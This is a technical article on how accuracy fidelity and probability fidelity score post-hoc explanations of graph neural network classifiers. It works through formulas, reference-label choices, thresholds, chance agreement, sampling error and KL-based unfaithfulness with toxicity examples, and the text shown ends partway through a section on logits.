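# Accuracy fidelity and probability fidelity: two ways to measure how well a post-hoc explanation reproduces a classifier's predictions

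## What a fidelity score compares

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a trained machine-learning model made a prediction. A separate method, called an explainer, produces it without changing the model. Researchers often judge an explanation by its fidelity, which is how closely the predictions it yields match the model's own. Accuracy fidelity compares predicted labels, such as "toxic" and "not toxic", while probability fidelity compares the probabilities behind those labels. Both are often just called "fidelity", but they can give the same explanation very different scores.

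### From probabilities to a label

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as molecules into toxic and non-toxic. A molecule can be represented as a graph, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. A graph neural network (GNN) takes this graph and a list of features for each atom as input. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual design. Each layer recomputes an atom's features from those of its neighbours. After the last layer, the network takes the mean, maximum or sum over all the atoms to produce one vector for the whole molecule. A small conventional network then turns that vector into one probability per class, and these probabilities add up to 1.

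The label comes afterwards. In the notation of Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, a survey of explainers for graph models, the label of a graph $G$ is

$$\hat{y} = \operatorname{argmax} f(G)$$

where $f(G)$ is the list of class probabilities and argmax picks the class with the largest one. With two classes this amounts to a threshold of 0.5. With more classes, the winner may hold well under half of the probability.

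scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page in the documentation of a Python machine-learning library, treats the two steps as separate problems: estimating the chance of rain is one, and deciding whether to take an umbrella is the other. In its code example, a small decision tree gives two samples a probability of 0.06 for class 1 and two others a probability of 0.9583, and the labels come out as 0, 0, 1 and 1. A sample at 0.51 would get the same label as the ones at 0.9583.

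The 0.5 cut-off is a default, and often a poor one. Doctors who screen for tumours would rather follow up a false alarm than miss a cancer, so they need a much lower threshold. In another example on the page, which optimises a business measure for an insurance company, the best threshold is about 0.02. Moving the threshold changes the labels but not the probabilities.

### Getting a prediction out of an explanation

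A fidelity score compares the classifier's prediction with one obtained from the explanation. How we obtain that second prediction depends on the type of explanation.

Some explanations are themselves models. A surrogate is a simple model, such as a small decision tree, trained to imitate the complicated one. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) describes how to explain a single prediction this way, by making many altered versions of the molecule, recording the GNN's output for each, and fitting the simple model to those records. The hope is that even a very complicated function is simple enough near one input for a tree or a linear regression to approximate it. Because a surrogate makes its own predictions, the evaluator can test it simply by giving the same molecules to the GNN and the surrogate and comparing their answers. A decision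 tree can output class probabilities as well as labels, so either form of fidelity can be measured.

Other explanations pick out part of the input. A subgraph explanation of a toxic molecule is a set of atoms and bonds to which the explainer attributes the prediction, such as a nitrogen-containing group and the carbon ring next to it. A subgraph doesn't produce a prediction by itself, so the evaluator has to run the GNN again on the subgraph.

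Fidelity− is the change in the GNN's prediction when the model runs on the explanation alone, without the rest of the molecule. A low value means that the explanation is sufficient, since those atoms alone produce much the same prediction. Fidelity+ is the change when the model runs on the molecule with the explanation removed. A high value means that the explanation is necessary. A good explanation therefore has a low Fidelity− and a high Fidelity+.

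An explanation can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary for it. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) mentions a dataset of mutagenic molecules in which carbon rings with either an NH<sub>2</sub> or an NO<sub>2</sub> group count as valid explanations. If a molecule has both groups, the model might predict "mutagenic" from either one alone. An explanation that names only the NO<sub>2</sub> group could then be sufficient but not necessary, because deleting that group leaves the NH<sub>2</sub> group in place.

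The name of an explainer's family does not determine which test applies. GraphLime, for example, fits a surrogate, but it outputs importance scores for input features. Yuan and colleagues use such scores to select part of the input, then test that selection by running the model.

Keeping or deleting an explanation requires a definite list of its parts, but many explainers instead return a mask over the atoms, bonds or features. A hard mask marks each part with 1 (keep) or 0 (drop), whereas a soft mask gives each part a weight between 0 and 1. An evaluator can apply the soft weights directly to the input, but Yuan and colleagues warn of "introduced evidence", because any weight other than 0 or 1 may add meaning or noise that the original graph did not contain. It is unclear, for example, what a chemical bond at 40% strength would be. Hard masks avoid this problem, but *PowerGraph* (2024),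 a benchmark built on power grids, notes that they can break a connected graph into several pieces. With either kind of mask, the GNN may receive an off-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in its training data, and that alone can shift its prediction.

Evaluators differ in where they cut a soft mask to make it hard. Agarwal and colleagues keep the top 25% of nodes, edges or features. Longa and colleagues cut the same mask at 99 successive levels and average the results. *torch_geometric.explain*, the explanation module of the graph network library PyTorch Geometric, offers a fixed threshold, a top-k rule that keeps the original weights, and a top-k rule that sets them all to 1. Some cut is usually necessary because the library's function for extracting an explanation subgraph drops only the parts with zero weight. If a soft mask has tiny positive weights everywhere, the function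 returns the entire molecule, which reproduces the model's prediction perfectly but explains nothing. A fidelity score therefore depends on both the mask and the cut, and means little unless the write-up reports the cut.

The plus and minus signs also vary in meaning between papers. Jena, Shivottam and Mishra (2025), in *QGShap*, swap the usual meanings, so that Fid<sup>+</sup> keeps only the most important nodes and Fid<sup>−</sup> removes them. They also treat a low Fid<sup>−</sup> as a sign that removal changed the prediction substantially, although their formula gives a higher value when the prediction changes more. *Counterfactual Explanations for Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2026) defines fidelity as the proportion of nodes whose prediction stays the same, so it measures agreement, whereas Fidelity+ and Fidelity− measure change. For text classifiers, the same two tests are usually called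 "sufficiency" and "comprehensiveness". It is safest to check what input the model was given for the second prediction, and whether the reported score rises or falls as the difference between the two predictions grows.

### Fidelity, accuracy and plausibility

Fidelity measures how well an explanation reproduces the model's own prediction. It doesn't depend on whether the molecule is in fact toxic or on a chemist's opinion of the explanation. Suppose the GNN classifies a harmless molecule as toxic because of one chlorine atom that has no bearing on toxicity. An explanation that singles out that atom, and from which the GNN again predicts "toxic", has high fidelity. The prediction is wrong and a chemist would find the explanation absurd, but the model is at fault for both problems.

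A model's accuracy, in the ordinary sense, is how often its labels match the true ones. An explanation's plausibility is how convincing people find it, which researchers often measure as overlap with a "ground-truth" explanation that humans have specified in advance. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. In their example, a judge reads an explanation of a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, and believes it to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge. Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness tests to exclude human judgements and human-provided labels, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not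 need the explanation.

Scoring explanations against a ground truth can penalize an explainer that describes the model correctly. Agarwal and colleagues note that several different patterns in the data may predict the same label, and a trained GNN may have picked up only one of them, or something else entirely. An explainer that correctly reports what the model uses then scores badly if that differs from the ground truth. Their remedy is to build synthetic graphs that avoid such ambiguities. For real molecules and a model whose learned patterns are unknown, a low overlap with the accepted chemistry could be the fault of either the explainer or the model.

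Some fidelity scores also use true labels. Yuan and colleagues compare each new label with the model's original prediction, whereas Kakkad and colleagues compare it with the true label. They subtract the model's correct predictions on the explanation subgraphs from its correct predictions on the full graphs, and treat a lower result as better. If the GNN predicts "not toxic" from an explanation of the harmless molecule it called toxic, the explanation has failed to reproduce the model's prediction. It still gets the best possible score, because the GNN is wrong on the full graph and right on the subgraph.

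PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity* has a separate version for each standard, one for explaining the model and another for explaining the "phenomenon", meaning the true labels. (The phenomenon version takes absolute differences, so it does not reward the explanation in the example.) Longa and colleagues run their explainers only on graphs that the GNN classifies correctly, as does *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026). On those graphs the true label and the model's label are the same, so the choice between them makes no difference. But this restriction excludes the model's mistakes, which probably matter most to someone debugging a toxicity model.

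The word "accuracy" adds to the confusion because it has several meanings. It can mean how often the model predicts the true label. In the surveys by Yuan and colleagues and by Kakkad and colleagues, a metric named "Accuracy" measures how well an explanation matches the ground-truth explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the fidelity of a surrogate as its ability to mimic the model's decisions "as an accuracy score", where "accuracy" means agreement with the model. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology report, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) use "explanation accuracy" for whether an explanation correctly reflects how the system reached its output, which they stress is distinct from "decision accuracy". Accuracy fidelity uses the word in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. It is agreement between two sets of predicted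 labels, so an explanation can score perfectly even when the classifier is inaccurate.

High fidelity is weaker than faithfulness because two models can make the same predictions through different reasoning. A single model can also reach the same prediction in different ways when it runs on a whole molecule and on a fragment of it. Jacovi and Goldberg trace fidelity tests to the assumption that identical predictions imply identical reasoning, which they report without endorsing. Jena and colleagues caution that their own fidelity scores can stay high when an explainer gives its top score to the wrong nodes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy that rests on assumptions. If a surrogate's answers differ from the GNN's, it has certainly got something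 wrong about the GNN, but matching answers don't establish that it is right.

### Before or after the label

The evaluator can compare the predicted probabilities directly or convert them to labels first. Suppose the GNN returns these values for one molecule, its explanation, and the remainder.

| Input to the GNN | Probability of "toxic" | Label at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole molecule | 0.90 | toxic |
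| Explanation alone | 0.62 | toxic |
| Molecule without the explanation | 0.55 | toxic |

The label stays the same whether we keep only the explanation's atoms or delete them, so judged by labels the explanation is perfectly sufficient but not at all necessary. The model's probability for "toxic" does change, falling by 0.28 when only those atoms are kept and by 0.35 when they are deleted, which makes the explanation middling on both counts when judged by probabilities.

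Two recent papers both run the model on the original graph, the explanation subgraph and its complement, but they record different results. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) records the probability of the predicted class on each input, while *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (2026) records only whether the label stays the same. Probability comparisons of this sort keep the class fixed, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) specify in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. If the GNN predicts "toxic" for the original graph, the evaluator records the probability of "toxic" on all three inputs, even when another class becomes more probable.

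Users of a software library may choose between the two measures without noticing. In PyTorch Geometric, the `fidelity` function compares labels, so anyone who reports its score is reporting accuracy fidelity. A separate function, `unfaithfulness`, implements the measure of Agarwal and colleagues, which compares the full lists of class probabilities.

A label comparison also depends on a threshold that may be unrelated to the explanation. If the laboratory in the example raises its cut-off for "toxic" from 0.5 to 0.6, the molecule without its explanation, at 0.55, becomes "not toxic", and the other two labels stay the same. Judged by labels, the explanation now gets a perfect result, both necessary and sufficient, even though the GNN, the explanation and all three probabilities have not changed.

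## Measuring agreement in predicted labels

Accuracy fidelity gives each graph a yes-or-no result, usually whether the predicted label stays the same after the evaluator alters the input. The score is the average of those results.

### The formulas

In simplified notation, Yuan and colleagues define the label version of Fidelity+ as

$$\text{Fidelity+}^{acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbb{1}(w_i = r_i) - \mathbb{1}(d_i = r_i)\right)$$

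Here $N$ is the number of graphs. For graph $i$, $w_i$ is the label that the GNN predicts for the whole graph, and $d_i$ is the label it predicts after the evaluator deletes the explanation. The formula compares both predictions with the reference label $r_i$. $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Fidelity− replaces $d_i$ with $k_i$, the label that the GNN predicts when the evaluator keeps only the explanation:

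$$\text{Fidelity−}^{acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbb{1}(w_i = r_i) - \mathbb{1}(k_i = r_i)\right)$$

Yuan and colleagues call the reference label the "original prediction". If we take that literally, $r_i$ and $w_i$ are the same label, the first indicator is always 1, and each score is the share of graphs whose labels flip. Suppose that, across 200 molecules, deleting the explanation flips 120 labels and keeping only the explanation flips 30. Fidelity+ is then 0.60 (higher is better), and Fidelity− is 0.15 (lower is better).

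For a surrogate, the usual score is the plain agreement rate. If $s_i$ is the surrogate's label for graph $i$,

$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(s_i = w_i)$$

and higher is better. A surrogate with a fidelity of 0.85 and a subgraph explainer with a Fidelity− of 0.15 have the same level of agreement with the model, since each reproduces its label on 85% of the graphs.

Checking whether the predicted label flips gives only a yes-or-no result for each graph. In *Measuring What Matters*, a benchmark of graph explainers, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) get a finer result from labels alone. They rank a graph's edges by the importance the explainer gives them, delete them one at a time from the top, and count the deletions until the predicted label changes, stopping at 100. A low count means deleting a few top-ranked edges is enough to change the label. They treat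 this count as a measure of how concise an explanation is, and test the explanation's faithfulness separately.

### The reference label

The formula can also be read as comparing predictions with true labels, because Yuan and colleagues describe the score as a change in "prediction accuracy", which normally means agreement with true labels. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) and *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) both cite Yuan and colleagues' survey for this measure but use the true label as the reference. Both also take the absolute value of the difference for each graph, which Yuan and colleagues do not. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses the model's own prediction and writes the score directly as one minus the rate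 of agreement. If a paper specifies only that it used the label version of fidelity, its score could be any of these.

The choice can matter a lot. Suppose a GNN sorts molecules into "safe", "irritant" and "toxic", and an evaluator deletes the explanation from each of four molecules.

| True label | Label for whole molecule | Label without explanation | Own label as reference | True label, absolute | True label, signed |
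|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| toxic | toxic | safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| irritant | toxic | irritant | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| safe | irritant | toxic | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| safe | safe | safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Fidelity+** | | | **0.75** | **0.50** | **0** |

Three of the four labels changed, so Fidelity+ is 0.75 when measured against the model's own labels. The third molecule's label changed from one wrong class to another, so both indicators are 0 and the change adds nothing to either true-label score.

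The signed score also misses the other two flips, because they cancel. Deleting the explanation changed the GNN's prediction from right to wrong on the first molecule and from wrong to right on the second. A signed score against true labels is the GNN's accuracy on the whole graphs minus its accuracy on the altered ones, which here is 2/4 − 2/4 = 0. Deletion changed the prediction on three of the four molecules, so the score of 0 does not mean that the explanations were irrelevant to the model.

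The gap grows when a model has many classes and is often wrong. Graph-SST5, a dataset that Yuan and colleagues built by turning sentences into graphs, has five sentiment classes, and one of their GNNs labels only 44.3% of its test graphs correctly. If deleting an explainer's explanations always flipped the predicted label to one of the other four classes at random, Fidelity+ against the model's own labels would be 1. Against true labels, all the flips on correctly classified graphs would count, but only a quarter of the flips on the other 55.7% would change the label to the true class. The absolute version would be about 0.58 and the signed version about 0.30.

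With only two classes, the absolute version gives the same result as using the model's own label as the reference. If the label flips, exactly one of the two predictions must match the true label, so the difference is always 1 or −1. All six datasets in *GInX-Eval* have two classes, so its label scores would be the same with either reference. The signed version can give a different result with any number of classes, because gains and losses cancel.

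Fidelity concerns what the model predicts, right or wrong, so the model's own label is a better reference than the true label. A score based on true labels measures how much accuracy the model loses when part of the input is missing, but a model can change many of its predictions without losing any accuracy.

### PyTorch Geometric's `fidelity` function

The `fidelity` function in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity* uses formulas that, according to its docstring, come from *GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for evaluating graph explainers. The function takes an explainer and an explanation, runs the GNN once with the explanation's mask and once with the mask's complement, and converts both outputs to labels. It then returns Fidelity+ and Fidelity− as a pair.

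In "model" mode, the reference is the GNN's own label, so each score is the share of labels that flip:

$$\text{Fidelity+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(d_i \neq w_i) \qquad \text{Fidelity−} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(k_i \neq w_i)$$

In "phenomenon" mode, the reference is the true label. The function then also runs the GNN on the unaltered graph, and takes the absolute value of the difference between the two indicators before averaging:

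$$\text{Fidelity+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\mathbb{1}(w_i = r_i) - \mathbb{1}(d_i = r_i)\right|$$

with $k_i$ in place of $d_i$ for Fidelity−. In the example with four molecules, "model" mode would return a Fidelity+ of 0.75 and "phenomenon" mode 0.50. Neither mode computes the signed version.

The function reads the mode from the explainer's `explanation_type` setting, which PyTorch Geometric also uses to decide what type of explanation to compute. Two explainers with different settings therefore differ both in what they explain and in the formula used to score them, and their scores are hard to compare when there are more than two classes.

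The function averages over all the predictions the explanation covers. An explanation for a single molecule covers one prediction, so each score can only be 0 or 1. The user has to average these scores over a test set.

The function computes the complement as 1 minus the mask, which keeps exactly the parts that the explanation leaves out if the mask is hard. With a soft mask, however, a bond of weight 0.7 enters the first run at 0.7 and the second at 0.3, so the second run does not remove it. With a mask of 0.5 everywhere, the two inputs are identical, so Fidelity+ must equal Fidelity−. The formulas have their intended meaning only if the user makes the mask hard first.

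For a regression model, which predicts a quantity such as solubility instead of a class, the function stops with the error "Fidelity not defined for 'regression' models". Such a model has no labels to compare, and almost any change to the input changes its output a little. Nerini and colleagues count a regression prediction as changed once the output passes a set threshold, which in effect creates a label. *MEGAN* (2022), a paper on a graph attention network, keeps the numerical change but points out that it has no natural scale. A change of 0.8 is large for a probability, which has a maximum of 1, but could be large or trivial for another quantity. For regression, the paper therefore measures fidelity relative to the average result of ten random masks of the same sparsity.

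The function discards probabilities even for classifiers that supply them. Amara and colleagues consider the label version more suitable for classification and the probability version more suitable for regression. Their preference for labels in classification is debatable, because probabilities can change without changing the predicted label. The section "Measuring agreement in predicted probabilities" gives the formulas for comparing probabilities.

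### Agreement by chance

High agreement may only reflect an imbalance in the classifier's predictions. Suppose a GNN labels 90 of 100 molecules "non-toxic" and 10 "toxic". A surrogate that predicts "non-toxic" regardless of its input agrees with the GNN on 90% of the molecules.

Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two sets of labels, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

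where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each set kept its class proportions but the two were otherwise unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For the constant surrogate, $p_o$ is 0.90. The GNN says "non-toxic" 90% of the time and the surrogate 100% of the time, so

$$p_e = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.90$$

and kappa is 0.

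Suppose a small decision tree also labels 10 molecules "toxic", 5 of them the same as the GNN's. It agrees with the GNN on those 5 and on 85 of the "non-toxic" ones, so its agreement rate is again 90%. Its expected agreement is lower, at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and its kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.44. The plain agreement rate is the same for a tree that finds half of the GNN's toxic molecules and a surrogate that finds none.

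Subgraph explanations have the same problem if the GNN tends to predict one class whenever its input is small. Amara and colleagues found something like this in MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium, where their GNN predicted "non-toxic" for valid fragments of toxic molecules. If a GNN predicted "non-toxic" for every fragment, then with the same 90 to 10 split, Fidelity− would be 0.10 for any explainer, which looks like a good result. But the 10 flips would all be on the 10 toxic molecules, so Fidelity− would be 1 on the predictions that a toxicologist most wants explained.

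The score is worth reporting separately for each predicted class, with or without kappa. Kappa is undefined when every label in both sets is the same class. It also depends on the class proportions, so values from datasets with different proportions are hard to compare.

### Sampling error

An agreement rate on a sample of graphs is only an estimate of the rate on all the graphs the sample represents. If the graphs are independent, its standard error is

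$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

where $p$ is the agreement rate. The same formula applies to a flip rate. An approximate 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error.

| Agreement rate | 95% margin, 100 graphs | 95% margin, 1,000 graphs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | ±0.10 | ±0.03 |
| 0.90 | ±0.06 | ±0.02 |

These sample sizes are realistic. The datasets in *GInX-Eval* contain between 1,000 and 14,780 graphs, and a tenth of each is held out for testing, which gives test sets of 100 to just under 1,500 graphs. With 100 graphs, a measured agreement rate of 0.90 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.84 to 0.96. Results for a rare class are much less certain. If 10 of the 100 graphs are toxic and half of their labels flip, the standard error of the agreement rate for that class is 0.16.

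The formula is unreliable when the flip rate is near 0 or 1. If no label flips in 100 graphs, it gives a standard error of 0, although the true flip rate could easily be 1% or 2%. A common rule of thumb in this case puts the upper 95% limit on the flip rate at $3/N$, which is 3% for 100 graphs and 0.3% for 1,000.

When two explainers run on the same graphs, we can compare them more precisely by looking only at the graphs where one preserves the label and the other doesn't. Suppose explainer A preserves the label on 90 of 100 graphs and explainer B on 94, with B succeeding on 8 graphs where A fails and A succeeding on 4 where B fails. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 39% of the time, so the result is very weak evidence that B is better. With ten times as many graphs and the same proportions, the split would be 80 to 40, which would almost never happen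 by chance.

None of this accounts for randomness in the explainer. Nerini and colleagues run each explainer repeatedly on the same input to see how much its output varies. If the output varies a lot, an evaluator should also average the fidelity score over several runs.

### Moving the threshold

With two classes, the predicted label changes exactly when the threshold lies between the probability for the original input and the probability for the altered one. The distance between the two probabilities doesn't matter otherwise. Five molecules illustrate this, using the GNN's probability of "toxic" for each whole molecule and for its explanation alone.

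| Molecule | Whole molecule | Explanation alone | Flip at 0.3 | Flip at 0.5 | Flip at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.70 | no | no | no |
| B | 0.80 | 0.55 | no | no | yes |
| C | 0.65 | 0.45 | no | yes | yes |
| D | 0.40 | 0.35 | no | no | no |
| E | 0.25 | 0.10 | no | no | no |
| **Fidelity−** | | | **0** | **0.2** | **0.4** |

With the same ten probabilities, the explanations look perfectly sufficient at a threshold of 0.3 but fail on two of the five molecules at 0.6. Molecule A has one of the two largest drops, but its label doesn't flip at any of these thresholds.

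An extreme threshold can make the score meaningless. At 0.02, for example, all ten predictions in the table become "toxic". Fidelity− is 0, and would be 0 for any other explainer whose explanations kept the probability above 0.02. Fidelity+ would probably be close to 0 too, because deleting an explanation would rarely push the probability that low.

It is sensible to use the threshold that the classifier uses in practice, since its users act on the resulting labels. PyTorch Geometric's `fidelity` function has no threshold argument, so anyone who uses a threshold other than the library's own should compute the labels separately.

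The surrogate's threshold should match the classifier's. Suppose a laboratory lowers the GNN's threshold to 0.3 but leaves the surrogate tree's at the default of 0.5. Even if the tree reproduced the GNN's probabilities exactly, the two would disagree on the label of every molecule with a probability between 0.3 and 0.5, lowering the tree's accuracy fidelity.

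## Measuring agreement in predicted probabilities

Probability fidelity skips the conversion to labels and averages the change in a predicted probability. Yuan and colleagues track the probability of whichever class the GNN predicts for the whole graph. In simplified notation,

$$\text{Fidelity+}^{prob} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(p_i^{\text{whole}} - p_i^{\text{deleted}}\right)$$

$$\text{Fidelity−}^{prob} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(p_i^{\text{whole}} - p_i^{\text{kept}}\right)$$

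Here $p_i^{\text{whole}}$ is the probability of that class for the whole graph $i$. The other two terms are the probabilities of the same class when the evaluator deletes the explanation and when the evaluator keeps only the explanation. As with labels, higher Fidelity+ and lower Fidelity− are better.

The five molecules from the threshold example illustrate this. The GNN predicts "non-toxic" for D and E at a threshold of 0.5, so their rows give the probability of "non-toxic".

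| Molecule | Predicted class | Whole molecule | Explanation alone | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | toxic | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| B | toxic | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| C | toxic | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| D | non-toxic | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| E | non-toxic | 0.75 | 0.90 | −0.15 |
| **Fidelity−** | | | | **0.10** |

The threshold now affects the score only by determining which class's probability is used. At 0.3, molecule D is classified as "toxic", its change becomes 0.05, and Fidelity− rises to 0.12. At 0.6, Fidelity− is 0.10 again. The label version ranged from 0 to 0.4 over the same thresholds.

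Yuan and colleagues describe the probability version as "more sensitive" than the label version, and *PowerGraph* adopts it as "more precise" for classifying power grids. It is more sensitive because it registers changes in probability that don't change the label, such as molecule A's fall from 0.95 to 0.70. But it doesn't always respond more strongly. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the label, which counts as 1 in the label version but only 0.02 in the probability version.

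The standard error of the score is the standard deviation of the changes divided by $\sqrt{N}$. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, 100 graphs give a 95% margin of about ±0.04. When two explainers are compared on the same graphs, the formula applies to the difference between their changes on each graph.

### Signed and absolute changes

Signed changes can cancel when averaged. If keeping only the explanation lowers the probability by 0.3 for one molecule and raises it by 0.3 for another, the average signed change is 0, the same as if both probabilities had been reproduced exactly, while the average absolute change is 0.3. For the five molecules above, the absolute version of Fidelity− is 0.18 instead of 0.10. With two classes, the absolute version is also the same at every threshold, because a rise in one class's probability is an equal fall in the other's.

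Papers differ in how they treat the sign of a change in probability. Yuan and colleagues keep it. Amara and colleagues take absolute changes, as does *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025). Amara and colleagues also track the true class instead of the predicted one, and subtract the average from 1 so that higher is better. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, a study of text classifiers, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) count falls but treat every rise as 0, which keeps their scores between 0 and 1. A fall of 0.3 and a rise of 0.3 then average 0.15. They found similar overall trends without this rule.

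A negative Fidelity− means that the model gives its original prediction a higher probability from the explanation alone than from the whole input. Suppose a GNN gives "toxic" a probability of 0.80 for a molecule and 0.93 for the explanation alone. The simplest interpretation is that the discarded atoms counted against "toxic", but the probability may also have risen just because the fragment is unlike the molecules the GNN was trained on. Negative averages are common. When Yuan and colleagues left out 70% of each graph, the explainer SubgraphX had a negative average Fidelity− on five of six datasets, the lowest being −0.11.

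Since Yuan and colleagues treat lower values as better, −0.11 counts as better than 0. That makes sense if we only want to know whether the explanation is enough to support the predicted label. But −0.11 is worse than 0 if we want to know how closely the explanation reproduces the prediction, because the probabilities must be off by at least 0.11 on average. The signed score also favours explainers that select the evidence for a prediction and leave out the evidence against it. The signed average gives the direction of the change and the absolute average gives its size, so it is best to report both.

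A negative Fidelity+ means deleting the explanation made the model more confident. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, describes this as counter-intuitive if the deleted words were the reason for the prediction.

### One class or all classes

A score that tracks one class misses changes among the others. Suppose a GNN with three classes gives these probabilities.

| Class | Whole molecule | Explanation alone |
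|---|---|---|
| toxic | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| irritant | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| safe | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The label and the probability of "toxic" are both unchanged, so the explanation looks perfectly sufficient whether we compare labels or the probability of that one class. But the GNN's second choice has changed from "irritant" to "safe".

Total variation distance compares all the classes. If $P$ is the list of probabilities for the whole molecule and $Q$ the list for the explanation alone,

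$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |P_c - Q_c| = \frac{1}{2}(0 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25$$

This is the amount of probability that has moved from some classes to others. It ranges from 0 to 1, and with two classes it equals the absolute change in either class's probability.

KL divergence uses ratios instead of differences:

$$KL(P \| Q) = \sum_c P_c \ln\frac{P_c}{Q_c} = 0 + 0.3\ln\frac{0.30}{0.05} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.10}{0.35} \approx 0.41$$

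It is 0 when the two lists are identical and has no upper limit. Agarwal and colleagues convert it to a scale from 0 to 1 and call the result "unfaithfulness":

$$\text{Unfaithfulness} = 1 - e^{-KL(P \| Q)} \approx 1 - e^{-0.41} \approx 0.34$$

Lower values are better. The original prediction goes first in the divergence, and the order matters because putting $Q$ first changes the divergence to 0.35 and the unfaithfulness to 0.29. Software functions for KL divergence don't all take their arguments in the same order, so it is worth testing one on a small example like this.

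KL divergence can be extreme when a probability is close to 0. If the classifier gives two classes probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 and the surrogate gives them 1 and 0, the total variation distance is only 0.02, but the KL divergence from the classifier to the surrogate is infinite and the unfaithfulness is 1. This can easily happen with a surrogate decision tree, which gives a class a probability of exactly 0 in any leaf that has no training examples of that class.

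By contrast, KL divergence is close to zero for small changes in probability, because it is roughly proportional to the square of the change. If the probability of "toxic" falls from 0.52 to 0.48, the label flips and the total variation distance is 0.04, but the unfaithfulness is only 0.003.

In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested GNNs that produce their own explanations. They call unfaithfulness a "smoother version" of the label-based Fidelity−, and found that the two usually behaved similarly. But one model, ProtGNN, had an unfaithfulness of 0.00 on the MUTAG molecules and a label-based Fidelity− of 0.10. They suggest that the changes in probability were so small that they rounded to zero, yet still flipped some labels. Random subgraphs of the same size also had an unfaithfulness of 0.00 but a worse label-based score of 0.18, so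 only the label-based score showed a difference between ProtGNN's explanations and random ones. This evidence is weak because each test set had only about 19 molecules and the scores varied between runs.

*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) treats KL divergence, the absolute one-class change and label agreement as options within a single formula. For each graph, the formula averages the chosen quantity over several altered versions, then converts the average $a$ to a sufficiency score $e^{-a}$, where higher is better. The conversion suits KL divergence, which has no upper limit. An absolute change in probability cannot exceed 1, however, so its lowest possible score is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, and a score of 0.40 would be close to the worst possible.

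The order of averaging and converting also matters. Agarwal and colleagues convert each graph's divergence to an unfaithfulness score, then average the scores over the test set. For two graphs with divergences of 0 and 2, this gives an average unfaithfulness of 0.43, while averaging the divergences first gives 0.63.

A one-class score is enough when the explanation is only supposed to account for the predicted class. If users also look at the other classes, total variation distance is usually the better choice, because it is easier to interpret than unfaithfulness and a single probability near 0 can't dominate it.

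### Probabilities and logits

Neural classifiers usually compute a score called a logit for each class, and then convert the logits to probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_c$ is the logit for class $c$. With two classes, the difference between the logits is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. We can think of it as the balance of evidence between the classes. It has no upper or lower limit, whereas a probability flattens out, or saturates, as it approaches 0 or 1.

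Suppose deleting an explanation divides the odds of "toxic" by ten, which lowers the log-odds by 2.3. How much the probability falls depends on its starting value.

| Probability before | Probability after | Change | Flip at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.47 | yes |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.43 | yes |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.08 | no |
| 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.009 | no |

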